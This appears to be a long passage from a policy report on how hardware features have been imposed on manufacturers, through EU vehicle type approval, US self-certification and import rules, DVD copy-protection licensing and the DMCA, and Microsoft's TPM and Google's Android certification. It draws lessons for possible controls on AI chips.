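Porsche gave up the Macan's EU sales and kept selling the unmodified car elsewhere, including in the United States and Britain. The Gentleman Racer's *Porsche Phasing Out Macan & 718 Boxster/Cayman* (2024) repeats a German magazine's report that the EU accounted for only about a third of the model's sales. Automotive World had listed Britain among the places where the UN regulation would apply to all new vehicles by July 2024. The Macan's continued sale there suggests that signing up to a UN regulation did not make it compulsory.

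A manufacturer in Porsche's position must first decide whether the strict market is worth a redesign. In a hypothetical case where the redesign costs €100 million and the manufacturer earns €5,000 on each car, it must sell 20,000 more cars in that market to break even. It might do that easily with a model that has six years left, but might not with one due for replacement next year.

If the redesign goes ahead, the manufacturer's decision to fit the feature everywhere still depends on whether that costs more per car than keeping two versions in production. Bradford's theory allows for this, because she expects the effect only where companies can't cheaply divide production between markets.

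The Brussels effect is more likely with new designs than with old ones. S&P Global Mobility describes manufacturers moving to centralised electronics whose processors have the necessary security functions built in. Once a company has developed such a system for Europe, it has little reason to develop a less secure one for other countries. However, the United States doesn't recognise UN approvals and keeps its own safety standards, so manufacturers already build somewhat different cars for American buyers.

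### How Volkswagen got non-compliant cars approved

In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software designed to cheat emissions tests. The software used signals such as speed and steering-wheel position to detect when a car was being tested in a laboratory. It turned the emission controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

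European authorities had approved these cars, which passed the required tests. EU law already banned such "defeat devices", but the authorities measured emissions in laboratories under conditions the manufacturer knew in advance. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

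The United States uses self-certification for vehicle safety but requires an EPA certificate before sale for emissions. Volkswagen had obtained those certificates too, so European type approval alone does not explain the failure. The failure came from relying on a predictable test that the product's software could detect. An AI chip could pass an inspection in the same way if its firmware turned on a required function only during inspections.

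The 2018 regulation, which the European Union adopted after the scandal, tries to make cheating harder in several ways:

- Authorities and laboratories can demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms.
- When a test allows a range of conditions, inspectors checking production must pick values at random.
- Each country must test cars after they reach the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before and a minimum of five.
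- The European Commission runs its own tests, and may not use the laboratory that did the original ones.
- The Commission can fine a company up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, unless a country has already penalised it for the same offence.

A fault in 100,000 cars could bring a manufacturer fines of up to €3 billion. However, a country that registers two million vehicles a year has to carry out only 50 tests. That may be enough to catch a cheat that affects every car of a popular model, but a problem in a rare model could easily go unnoticed.

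### US self-certification

No US agency approves a car's safety design before the car goes on sale. Under 49 U.S.C. 30112, nobody may manufacture for sale, sell or import a new vehicle unless it complies with the federal safety standards and carries the manufacturer's certification. The manufacturer decides how to determine that the car complies, then certifies this on a permanent label. It may not certify a car if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certification is false.

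The standards apply to both domestic and foreign manufacturers. The law also treats a company that imports vehicles for resale as a manufacturer, so the government can take action against a company inside the country. A foreign manufacturer must appoint a US agent to receive legal papers.

The importer files form HS-7 with customs at the border, declaring the legal basis on which the vehicle may enter. For an ordinary new car, the importer declares that the car meets the standards and has the manufacturer's label. Other boxes cover exceptions, such as vehicles at least 25 years old and those imported temporarily for research.

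A car that doesn't meet US standards can usually enter for permanent road use only through a registered importer, a company that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has authorised to modify such vehicles. NHTSA must first decide that the model can be modified to comply. The importer then posts a bond worth 150 percent of the vehicle's dutiable value and has 120 days to do the work. If it fails, it must export the car or risk losing the bond. This procedure suits individual imports but would be an expensive way to bring in a whole product line.

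The government checks ordinary cars mainly after they go on sale. NHTSA buys and tests some of them, and it investigates complaints. When a car doesn't comply, the manufacturer must notify the owners and fix the problem free of charge. NHTSA can also seek fines. In 2015 Congress set the maximum at $21,000 per violation and $105 million for a related series of violations, and these limits have since risen with inflation.

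A fault can go unnoticed for years under this system. In early 2024, Tesla recalled almost 2.2 million cars, some from as early as the 2012 model year, because the lettering on some warning lights was smaller than the standards required. NHTSA had discovered the problem in a routine audit. Tesla could correct the lettering with a software update, but a missing physical part would have been much harder to add. If an AI chip lacked a required circuit, the only real remedy might be to replace the chip.

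Self-certification has still made hardware uniform. The United States required rear-view cameras in all new cars from May 2018, after a phase-in that covered 10 percent of each manufacturer's production from May 2016 and 40 percent from May 2017. This gave manufacturers more freedom than the EU's two dates, because they could choose which models to change first. The camera's visibility also helped, because anyone can see whether a car has one. A false certification would be less likely to be discovered for a feature that buyers and competitors can't easily see.

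### The connected-vehicle rule

The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule restricts technology based on who produces it. The rule applies to companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia, including those owned or controlled by either country's government or nationals and those subject to either country's jurisdiction or direction. The department acted under existing emergency economic powers, so it didn't need a new law from Congress.

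The rule covers two systems in passenger vehicles that weigh no more than 10,000 pounds. The first is the vehicle connectivity system, the equipment that lets a car communicate by cellular, satellite, Wi-Fi or similar radio links. The second is the automated driving software in cars that can drive themselves without constant supervision.

| What the rule bans | Starting with |
|---|---|
| Connectivity or automated-driving software with a Chinese or Russian link | Model year 2027 |
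| Sales of connected cars by manufacturers with such a link | Model year 2027 |
| Imports of connectivity hardware with such a link | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

The software ban began to affect sales in 2026, as the first 2027 models reached dealers. The rule exempts software that existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no company with a Chinese or Russian link maintains or alters it after that date. Hardware got a longer transition because manufacturers need more time to find new suppliers and test their parts.

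The ban on sales by linked manufacturers applies even to cars they build in the United States. Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by the Chinese group Geely, told the Commerce Department in 2024 that the proposed rule would effectively stop it from selling cars in the country, including those built in South Carolina. Such a company can ask for a specific authorization.

Other manufacturers and hardware importers must submit a declaration of conformity each year, at least 60 days before the first import or sale it covers. They declare that they aren't dealing in banned technology, and they must keep supporting records for ten years. The Commerce Department doesn't test the cars or approve the declarations. To check a declaration, it has to ask for the records and trace who supplied the software and parts, sometimes through several layers of subcontractors.

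The EU and the United States have used different kinds of rule to address the same worry, that someone could hack or spy on cars remotely. Regulation 155 requires security measures from every manufacturer but doesn't ban suppliers because of their nationality. The American rule, like other producer exclusions, sets no security requirements for the suppliers that remain, so a car with a badly designed modem from an American company could satisfy it.

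### What the authorities can catch before sale

The three procedures leave different problems for the authorities to discover later:

| Procedure | What authorities can catch before sale | What they usually catch only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | A design that lacks a required feature or fails a test | Software that cheats the test, or production that departs from the approved design |
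| US self-certification | Imports without a valid label or declaration | A missing or faulty feature in a car that the manufacturer has certified |
| US connected-vehicle rule | A missing declaration, or a banned link that the company discloses | A false declaration, or a banned supplier hidden further up the supply chain |

Only type approval requires an independent check that the feature is present before the first sale. That check matters most for hardware that a manufacturer can't add later. Approval before sale offers less protection for a feature that depends on firmware, because an update can later change how the product behaves. The EU therefore also requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates.

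## How did private licensing bodies bind device makers?

A private organisation can impose a hardware feature on every manufacturer if it controls something they all need. The film and electronics industries did this with the DVD. Film studios encrypted their discs, and manufacturers could lawfully get the keys to play them only by signing a licence that required copy controls in their players. US copyright law made it risky to sell a player without the licence.

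### The DVD licence, step by step

In the mid-1990s, film studios feared that consumers would make high-quality copies of digital discs, while electronics and computer companies wanted protection that added little to the cost of their products. The three industries settled on the Content Scramble System (CSS), which Matsushita and Toshiba had developed, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc.* (2009). In 1999 the two companies transferred licensing of CSS to the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), a non-profit body with members from all three industries.

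The method has four steps:

1. The licensor controls a technology that devices need. CSS scrambles the film on a disc, and a player can't show it without secret keys.
2. Every manufacturer signs a standard contract. Applicants for the CSS licence can't negotiate any of its terms.
3. The contract sets design rules. Compliance rules cover what a product may do, such as which outputs may carry the film. Robustness rules cover how well it must resist tampering.
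4. The licensor acts against violations, either by suing or, in later systems, by revoking a product's keys.

The design rules turned a licence for a decryption method into a hardware mandate. They required regional playback controls, which stop a player from playing discs meant for another part of the world, and restricted analogue and digital outputs. According to an early paper on the licence, hosted by Tech Insider, manufacturers had to commit to these rules before they received the keys, and their devices had to be difficult to modify for copying.

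The licence also controlled the supply of parts. Under the December 2000 version of DVD CCA's *CSS License Agreement*, a chip maker could sell unprotected decryption chips only to other licensees, although finished players that met the rules could be sold to anyone. A factory without a licence therefore had no legitimate source for the main component. DVD CCA still applies this rule, and a company needs a licence even to receive such a chip, according to its page *Content Scramble System (CSS)*.

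Some chip makers broke the rules, so film studios sued them. The licence gave studios the right to enforce parts of a manufacturer's contract with DVD CCA. In April 2006 the studios won a court order against Sunplus, the world's second-largest maker of DVD chips. It was the sixth such order, and courts had now bound all the major DVD chip makers to the licence, according to CDRinfo's *Court Orders DVD Chip Makers to License CSS Protection* (2006). The studios then planned to turn to the makers of finished players. Starting with the chip makers made sense because a few of them supplied many player brands.

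DVD CCA could tighten the rules after a manufacturer had signed. Licensees normally had 18 months to adopt a change, or about 60 days in an emergency if the change didn't require a substantial redesign. Changes had to apply equally to all licensees, and DVD CCA couldn't offer any company terms that would seriously weaken the system's security. One version of the rules, quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of Standard Resolution Outputs Clause in Contracts*, required manufacturers to stop making players with a certain analogue output if a protection standard for it was not ready by the end of March 2004.

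The contract also gave DVD CCA a way to reach foreign manufacturers. Every licensee had to accept the authority of California's courts and appoint an agent in the state to receive legal papers. The FCC similarly requires a US agent, but DVD CCA's licensees also agreed in advance to follow the design rules wherever they sold their players. Governments could still affect the supply of keys. Under Matsushita's *Amended and Restated CSS Interim License Agreement* (1999), the company released the specifications only after the Japanese government gave its approval, probably because of export controls on encryption.

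CSS had no practical way to recover once its keys became public, so the industry gave its successor, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) used on Blu-ray discs, a better way to revoke keys. If someone extracts the keys from a player, new discs can leave those keys out. The player can still play old discs but not new releases, as IEEE Spectrum's *Loser* explains. This puts pressure on the manufacturer to protect its keys, though honest owners of the same player also lose access to new releases until they get new keys. AACS LA's *AACS Content Provider Agreement* (2021) calls the design requirements "Compliance and Robustness Rules". HDCP, which protects digital video on its way from a player to a screen, used the same combination of keys, licence and design rules.

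### How section 1201 reached companies without a licence

Licensing contracts bound only the companies that signed them. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) also restricted companies that hadn't signed. Section 1201, reproduced in the US Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids making, importing or selling products designed mainly for that purpose, and a parallel provision covers measures that prevent copying.

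Under the general rule in section 1201(c)(3), products need not respond to any particular protection measure, provided they don't otherwise break the ban on circumvention tools. A company could therefore sell a disc player without CSS, but that player couldn't show the studios' films. If the company added a descrambler without a licence, it risked a lawsuit under section 1201.

Hollywood studios first tested this law against DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs without a licence and began to circulate in late 1999. Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two others had worked out the algorithm and keys from a licensed player. Eight studios sued people who had posted the program online, including Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine.

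Corley's side argued that DeCSS would help people play DVDs on computers running Linux, which then had no licensed player. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected this defence in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). It held that the programmers' motives were irrelevant to whether the defendants had distributed a circumvention tool, and that it was illegal to post the program or knowingly link to other sites that offered it. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001.

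The decision protected the licence by making it unlawful to distribute the main alternative, unlicensed decryption software, in the United States. Copies of DeCSS still remained available. A court order could deter an electronics company with assets and a brand, but it was much less effective against anonymous people sharing a small program.

### Copy protection for video recorders

Section 1201(k) went further and directly imposed a hardware mandate. It required analogue video recorders to respond to copy-protection technology from a single company, Macrovision. The text doesn't name Macrovision, but it specifies the company's "automatic gain control" technology and a second method, "colorstripe".

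A video recorder has a circuit that adjusts the strength of the incoming signal. Macrovision's method added pulses to a film's signal that misled this circuit, so that a copy came out distorted while a television showed the original normally. Some recorders weren't affected because of their design. From April 2000, 18 months after the Act became law, nobody could make, import or sell a new VHS recorder in the United States unless it conformed. To conform, a recorder had to either detect the protection and refuse to record, or make a recording with a "meaningfully distorted or degraded display" (govinfo, *Title 17—Copyrights*).

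Congress exempted recorders for professional use and second-hand ones that had been legal when new. For rare formats such as Beta, the requirement applied only once annual sales passed a threshold. Congress also limited how copyright owners could use the technology. For example, they could apply it to rented cassettes and pay-per-view films but not to ordinary television broadcasts, so viewers could still record those.

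The DVD licence required players to add Macrovision's signals to their analogue output, and section 1201(k) required video recorders to respond to those signals. Neither rule would have been enough alone, because a recorder can't respond to a signal the player doesn't send.

### When licensees broke the rules

Two later cases involved companies that had signed the CSS licence and then used it to build products the studios disliked. Kaleidescape's home cinema system, which could cost $10,000, copied DVDs onto hard disks so that owners could watch them without the disc. DVD CCA sued Kaleidescape for breach of contract in December 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State appeals court rules against Kaleidescape in DVD case* (2009).

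DVD CCA kept its technical specifications secret by giving them to licensees only after they had signed, which weakened its case against Kaleidescape. In 2007 a California trial court decided that one of these documents, the General Specifications, was not part of Kaleidescape's contract, so the company had not broken the licence by making permanent copies of DVDs.

An appeals court reversed the trial court's ruling in August 2009. As Loeb & Loeb's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Kaleidescape, Inc* (2009) explains, the appeals court held that the General Specifications bound Kaleidescape even though the licence did not name them, and sent the case back. In 2012 the trial court found a breach and ordered a permanent injunction. Kaleidescape appealed, then settled. The injunction took effect on 30 November 2014, according to DVD CCA's *News*, almost ten years after the lawsuit began.

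RealNetworks, a software company, took Kaleidescape's 2007 victory as a sign that such products were legal. It signed the CSS licence that August and developed RealDVD, a program that saved DVDs to a computer's hard drive. One of its executives wrote in an internal email that the licence had "failed to state that the disk must be present in the drive". The program went on sale for $29.99 on 30 September 2008. Three days later a federal court ordered the company to stop selling it.

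RealNetworks argued that it had a licence and used the keys that came with it. The court ruled in August 2009 that the licence covered playing a film from its disc. When RealDVD played a saved copy, it skipped most of the checks that CSS required, including the exchange in which the drive and the player verify each other. This was circumvention under section 1201, even though the company had obtained the keys lawfully. In 2010 RealNetworks accepted a permanent ban and paid $4.5 million towards its opponents' legal costs (Copyright and Technology, *MPAA Wins Settlement in RealDVD Case*, 2010).

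The legal basis probably explains much of the difference in speed. Against Kaleidescape, DVD CCA had relied on contract law and had to prove which documents made up the agreement. Against RealNetworks, the studios could also rely on a statute, which didn't depend on how well the licence was drafted. They also had more reason to hurry, since a $30 program could reach many more households than a $10,000 system.

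### Was the licence a cartel?

RealNetworks also challenged the arrangement under antitrust law. It claimed that the studios had agreed not to license products that copied DVDs, while preparing to sell digital copies of their own. Its lawyer told the court that a representative of Paramount had said, "I'll require blood money to break the cartel". RealNetworks argued that if the agreement was illegal, the studios couldn't use it to keep RealDVD off the market.

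The argument had some merit because competing studios held six of the 12 seats on DVD CCA's board, and together they could influence which devices were allowed to play almost every major film. A studio that set unreasonable licence terms on its own might have lost sales to its rivals, but a common licence removed that risk.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the antitrust claims in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc.* in January 2010. Its main reason was that RealNetworks' losses came from the court's own injunction against RealDVD, which was probably illegal, not from any harm to competition. RealDVD also bypassed two other copy-protection systems that some studios added to their discs, so the court would have blocked it even if RealNetworks had been free to copy CSS discs.

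The court also reasoned that the licence gave studios a shared way to protect films without obliging them to release films only on CSS discs. Studios were free to make separate deals for digital copies, as some had done with Apple and Amazon, and RealNetworks could have sought such deals too.

The ruling gives only limited support for common licences. RealNetworks did not directly challenge the existence of DVD CCA or the CSS licence, so the court never had to decide whether competitors may jointly set design rules for another industry's products. The studios' freedom to make separate deals also helped them in this case, so the outcome could be different if the members of a licensing body promised to deal only with approved devices.

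### Patents and customs seizures

Besides the CSS licence, a manufacturer needed permission to use patents on the DVD format itself. Electronics companies held these patents and formed groups to license many of them jointly. One group included Philips, Sony and Pioneer, and another included Toshiba, Hitachi and Matsushita.

By around 2002, Chinese factories were exporting many cheap players, and many of the factories had not paid to use these patents. The patent holders demanded royalties and threatened to sue. They could also apply pressure faster through European customs rules, which let a patent owner ask officers to detain goods that appeared to infringe its rights. Customs officers held some shipments, and the Chinese manufacturers' trade association negotiated royalty terms with the patent groups.

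For an exporter, a detained shipment can be more damaging than a distant lawsuit because it delays delivery and alarms the retailer waiting for the goods. But seizure works only where the patent is in force. The patent holders wanted payment, and their demands did not add a safety or copy-control feature to any player, though they could have attached design rules to their licences, as DVD CCA did. The episode shows how a private licensor can get help at the border, but it is not an example of a hardware mandate.

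### Why manufacturers signed, and why copying continued

Manufacturers accepted the CSS licence because few people would buy a DVD player that couldn't play Hollywood films. By early 2000 the studios had released more than 4,000 films on DVD in the United States, and consumers were buying over a million discs a week, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York in an earlier ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*. In 2007 the studios earned about $12.5 billion from DVD sales and $2 billion from rental outlets, against roughly $800 million from downloads, video on demand and pay-per-view.

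Unlike the vendors in the earlier two-vendor example, a DVD player manufacturer couldn't gain by leaving out the unwanted feature, in this case copy controls. If it did, it lost legal access to the keys needed to play films, which were the main reason to buy its product. The licensing condition therefore worked even if buyers didn't value the copy controls, as long as they valued the films.

The system was vulnerable because, as its specifications stated, its security depended on keeping its keys and algorithms secret. Under the licence, each manufacturer could initially show the keys to no more than three employees for each type of product it made, and had to store the documents in a safe or an equally secure electronic system. But hundreds of companies held licences, and a weakness in one company's player was enough to expose the whole system. The encryption was also weak by later standards,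 with a 40-bit key compared with 128 bits in AACS.

Unlicensed copying software then spread to ordinary computers, where the design rules for players had no effect. Some studios paid for extra protection, which appeared on 55 of the 300 top DVD titles of 2005 to 2007. The licence still kept copying features out of most mainstream players, and the court in the RealNetworks case considered CSS effective because it stopped the average consumer. The specifications aimed only to deter "casual users". AI chip controls would have to resist companies and governments with far more money and expertise than casual users, so a system as easy to bypass as CSS would not be enough.

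### What could play the same role for AI chips?

An AI chip equivalent of CSS would have to be something every vendor needs and can't easily replace. Its owner would also have to be able and willing to withhold it from vendors in other countries. The studios had a strong commercial reason to insist on copy controls. It is less clear why a technology company would turn away customers to enforce location checks or usage reporting, unless a government required it.

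One candidate is the interconnect, the technology that links chips to work on the same task. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a chip with poor connections is of limited use for training. Nvidia has begun to license its NVLink interconnect to other chip designers and could in principle attach hardware conditions to the licence. But Google and Huawei have their own interconnects, and other vendors can use open standards, so such a licence would mainly bind companies that had already chosen to work with Nvidia.

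The software stack, meaning the programs that translate an AI developer's code into instructions for the chip, has a similar limitation. Many developers rely on Nvidia's CUDA, and switching can take a lot of work, but CUDA is made for Nvidia's chips, so its rivals have had to build alternatives. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, runs on chips from several vendors, but its open-source licence lets anyone use and modify it, so its maintainers couldn't withdraw existing versions from a vendor that refused a new hardware rule.

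Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the closest parallel to films on a disc. A developer could encrypt the weights and release the key only to chips that contain a required feature. Some AI chips can already send a remote party cryptographic evidence of their identity and firmware, which the developer could check before releasing the key. A chip vendor would then have to include the feature if its customers wanted to run that model.

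This would work best if the model had no good substitute. A person who wants to see a particular film usually won't accept a different one, but a business can often switch to another AI model that does the same job, so a condition on one model might send customers to its competitors. Several leading developers would have to impose the condition together, which would raise the cartel question again. Even then, people could still download other models whose developers publish the weights.

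The biggest gap is that encrypted weights could influence which chips people use to run existing models, but would give their owners little control over the chips used to train new ones. A DVD player was of little use without the studios' films, but a company with enough chips, data and expertise can train a new model without anyone else's weights. A Chinese developer could do this on Huawei's chips without a key from an American company.

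## How do operating-system owners set hardware requirements?

The owner of a popular operating system can require a hardware feature by refusing to certify or license its software for devices that lack the feature. Microsoft used this power to put a security chip, or equivalent firmware, in most new Windows PCs, and Google sets similar conditions for Android phones. An operating-system owner can act faster than a regulator and needs no new law, but its rules bind only the manufacturers that need its system, and it can waive them.

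### What the security hardware does

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores a computer's cryptographic keys and records which software the computer loads as it starts. It can be a separate chip on the motherboard, part of a larger chip, or firmware that runs in a protected area of the main processor. According to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*, a TPM only responds to commands from the rest of the computer.

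If a laptop uses a TPM to protect its disk encryption key, a thief who removes the drive can't read it on another computer, because the TPM is still in the laptop. If someone tampers with the laptop's startup software, the TPM's record of that software no longer matches the expected one, and the TPM doesn't release the key. The laptop can also send a signed copy of the record to a remote server, which lets an employer check the machine before allowing it onto the company network. Some features proposed for AI chips would need a similar check, because a distant government or company would have to know that a chip's firmware was genuine.

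Secure Boot is a related firmware feature that checks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, when the computer starts. If the bootloader's digital signature isn't on a list of trusted ones, the firmware doesn't run it. Microsoft's *Secure Boot* explains that the feature is mainly meant to stop bootkits, malicious programs that start before Windows and are then almost impossible to detect.

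### Who controls the list of trusted software?

Microsoft began requiring Secure Boot on certified PCs with the release of Windows 8 in 2012. Mangefeste's *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI* explained that the company was using its certification programme to make sure manufacturers turned the feature on by default.

This meant that a PC certified for Windows might not start Linux or any other rival system. For PCs with x86 processors, the usual kind, Microsoft addressed the problem by requiring manufacturers to let users add other signatures or switch Secure Boot off. But it prohibited an off switch on devices with ARM processors, such as tablets (Redmond Channel Partner, 2012). Mangefeste had written that "the customer is in control of their PC", but this was true only of x86 machines.

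The hardware feature was much the same in both cases, and the certification rules determined whether it also locked out competitors. Microsoft had a small share of the tablet market, so it may have thought a lockout there carried less antitrust risk.

### From optional part to requirement

TPMs had been available for years, mostly in business PCs, before Microsoft required them. In 2013 the company planned to require TPM 2.0 for certification from 2015, according to PC Perspective's *New Hardware Certification Requirements for Windows 8.1 Coming in 2014 and 2015* (2013). It dropped the plan in December 2013. Microsoft's *Windows Hardware Certification Requirements for Client and Server Systems* says the changes would give its partners "greater flexibility" in designing their products, and keeps the TPM requirement only for PCs with connected standby, a sleep mode in which the machine stays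 online. TechRadar's *Hardware vendors can avoid TPM 2.0 for Windows 11 if needed* attributes the reversal to objections from hardware vendors.

Microsoft tried again with Windows 10, and this time it went ahead:

| Date | What Microsoft did | Computers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Planned a TPM 2.0 requirement for 2015, then withdrew it | New PCs certified for Windows 8.1 |
| 28 July 2016 | Required TPM 2.0, turned on by default | New models with desktop editions of Windows 10 |
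| October 2021 | Made TPM 2.0 a condition of installing Windows 11 | New and existing PCs |
| 14 October 2025 | Ended normal support for Windows 10 | PCs still running Windows 10 |
| June 2026 | Extended free security updates to October 2027 | Consumers' Windows 10 PCs |

The 2016 requirement applied to new models and to existing models that received a major hardware change, such as a different processor. It did not cover PCs already in use or, according to gHacks' *Find out if your computer supports TPM*, PCs that people built themselves.

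For five years, a PC without a TPM could still run the latest version of Windows. Windows 11 made the TPM a requirement in 2021, when many PCs in use already had one. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, told TechRepublic that the company had consulted businesses about their upgrade plans, and TechRepublic's *Windows 11* (2021) gives four to five years as a typical replacement cycle. A government could phase in an AI chip feature the same way, by requiring it in new chips several years before anyone had to use it.

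When Microsoft announced Windows 11, many owners discovered that their PCs had a TPM that was turned off, even though the 2016 rule required manufacturers to enable it. Some of these PCs were probably self-built.

### Why PC makers complied

Most people who buy a PC other than a Mac expect it to come with Windows. Manufacturers need a licence from Microsoft to preinstall it. Microsoft said it would enforce the 2016 requirement through its hardware certification programme, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices*.

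To get a new PC design certified, the manufacturer runs Microsoft's test software on it and submits the results, and Microsoft lists the products that pass. Microsoft's *Windows Hardware Compatibility Program Specifications and Policies* also requires the computer's components to have passed compatibility tests. Suppliers of parts such as network cards therefore have to meet Microsoft's requirements too, even if they never deal with PC buyers.

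A manufacturer that objected to the TPM could have sold PCs with Linux, but it would have lost most of its customers. As with the DVD licence, manufacturers accepted a feature that few buyers had asked for so that they could offer Windows, which nearly all buyers wanted.

Microsoft needed the manufacturers too, which helps explain why it gave way in 2013. A version of Windows that few companies would build PCs for would have failed commercially. By 2016 complying was easier, since manufacturers could provide the TPM in firmware instead of buying a separate chip. TechRadar suggests that Microsoft had been waiting for TPM 2.0 to become more widely available.

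Microsoft also had a security reason to insist on hardware requirements. According to TechRepublic, turning on Windows' existing hardware-based security features reduced malware infections by 60 percent, but few PCs came with them on because of worries about speed and compatibility. That figure covers a group of features, not the TPM alone, but it suggests why Microsoft didn't want to leave the choice to manufacturers, who would have had to deal with complaints about slow PCs.

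### Changing the rule and waiving it

When Microsoft announced Windows 11 in June 2021, its documentation required at least TPM 1.2 and recommended version 2.0. Within days, the company changed the documentation to require version 2.0, as CRN's *Microsoft Now Says Windows 11 TPM Requirement Is For Version 2.0* reported. Windows 11 came out in October, less than four months after the announcement. The FCC's component rule also took effect within three months of the final order, but the agency first had to propose it publicly and answer objections.

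Microsoft can also make exceptions to its requirements. Manufacturers may ask for permission to ship Windows 11 without an active TPM on special-purpose commercial systems, custom orders and machines with a customised copy of Windows. Microsoft later made the TPM and Secure Boot optional in an edition for cash machines, kiosks and industrial equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 LTSC 2024 arrives making TPM and Secure Boot optional*.

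Microsoft made an exception to its Windows 11 processor requirements that benefited one of its own products. Windows 11 generally requires an Intel processor of the eighth generation or later, but in 2021 Microsoft added a few older ones to the supported list. BetaNews' *Microsoft updates the Windows 11 minimum system requirements* reported that one of them, the Core 7820HQ, qualified only in selected devices, including Microsoft's Surface Studio 2. Microsoft said these devices had shipped with modern drivers, the programs that let Windows control the hardware. That may be a good technical reason, but no outside authority had to approve the exception, and a regulator that exempted its own products would face much harder questions.

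Microsoft required TPM 2.0 for servers later than for PCs. The module had been optional on most servers, but Microsoft announced that certification for the next major release of Windows Server would require it. The rule applied to server designs introduced after 1 January 2021, so manufacturers could keep selling older designs. The rule has limited relevance to AI data centres, which mostly run Linux. Because Linux is open source, nobody could withhold it from a chip vendor, although cloud companies could set their own conditions for the hardware they buy.

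### China's restrictions on foreign security chips

The same requirement was harder to apply in China, which restricts foreign encryption technology. Ye's *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* traces the ban on foreign TPM chips to 1999 and attributes it to national security concerns. China has developed an alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). It set up a group to work on the technology in 2006 and published a specification in December 2007, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

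TPM 2.0 seemed to offer a compromise. Unlike version 1.2, it can work with many encryption algorithms, so a country can use ones it trusts. China and Russia both voted for it as an international standard in 2015, according to the Trusted Computing Group (2015), the industry body that wrote the specification. Microsoft thought it might reduce the need for special configurations in some countries. Microsoft also gave manufacturers in China until 2018 to meet the requirement that applied elsewhere from 2016.

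When Windows 11 came out in October 2021, many people in China couldn't install it. One user complained on the social network Weibo that Dell had left the TPM out of laptops it sold there to comply with Chinese policy. The waiver of the TPM requirement covered only special-purpose and customised systems, so it did little to help people who had bought ordinary laptops in shops.

The restrictions still allow TPMs in some cases. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM*, part of a server manual, says customers in mainland China can't use the built-in TPM but can add either a TPM or its Chinese counterpart, a TCM, on a separate card. A draft Chinese national standard would have made the TCM compulsory in office equipment such as printers and scanners, but foreign suppliers objected in 2023 to the cost of replacing the TPMs in their products. The final version, published in September 2024, made the TCM optional.

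Dell apparently got around the conflict by making a separate version for China, as Nvidia did with its reduced-performance chips. China could likewise resist an AI chip feature controlled by a foreign company or government, particularly if Chinese officials thought the feature might reveal a chip's location or let someone abroad disable the chip.

### The PCs that couldn't move to Windows 11

Windows 11's hardware requirements excluded more than 400 million working computers, according to Alvi (2026) in *Over 400M PCs Are Now Considered E-Waste*. This figure is best treated as a rough estimate, and the TPM requirement doesn't account for all of it, because Windows 11 also excludes many older processors. Some PCs sold in 2016 and 2017 met the TPM requirement but had a processor that Microsoft no longer supported.

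Computers running Windows 10 kept working after support ended on 14 October 2025, so calling them "e-waste" is an overstatement. However, their owners no longer received security fixes automatically. According to Trebilcock and Morgan's *Windows 10 is now ending security support in October 2027*, users now have to take action to get them.

In June 2026 Microsoft extended free Windows 10 security updates for a second year, until 12 October 2027 (James, 2026). James also noted that a memory shortage was pushing up the price of new PCs. Some Windows 10 users have used workarounds to install Windows 11 without the required TPM.

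Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 system requirements in 2026* still lists the TPM as a requirement, so Microsoft has not dropped it. But the extension shows how hard it is to apply a hardware requirement to products that people already own. A PC maker can add a TPM to its next model at modest cost, but the owner of an old PC may have to replace the whole machine. Cutting off security updates completely would have left hundreds of millions of computers more exposed to attack, even though the requirement was meant to make computers more secure.

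### Google's conditions for Android phones

Any company can use the basic Android code without Google's permission, but a manufacturer needs a licence to include the Play Store, Google's app shop. To get one, the manufacturer must build phones that meet Google's compatibility requirements and pass its tests.

These requirements include security hardware. For example, a phone with a secure lock screen must keep its cryptographic keys in an environment isolated from the main operating system. Google exempted some models that had launched with earlier versions of Android, much as Microsoft exempted existing PCs. Phone makers accept such conditions because customers in most countries expect the Play Store and its apps.

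The Play Store isn't available in mainland China, so customers there don't expect it. Manufacturers such as Xiaomi and Oppo sell phones there with their own app stores, so a threat to withhold Google's apps has little force. Huawei lost access to those apps for its new phones in 2019 because of US export restrictions. Its phone sales outside China fell sharply, but it kept a large business at home and developed its own operating system, HarmonyOS. Cutting off a manufacturer can therefore encourage it to build a replacement, after which the platform owner no longer controls it.

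### Where antitrust law limits platform owners

Google could use access to its apps to extend its control to phones without them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), manufacturers could preinstall the Play Store and Google Search only if they promised not to sell any devices with versions of Android that Google hadn't approved.

In July 2018 the European Commission ruled that this promise was an abuse of Google's dominant position. It also objected to two other conditions:

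- Manufacturers had to preinstall Google Search and the Chrome browser to get the Play Store.
- Some manufacturers and mobile networks received a share of Google's advertising revenue only if they preinstalled no competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

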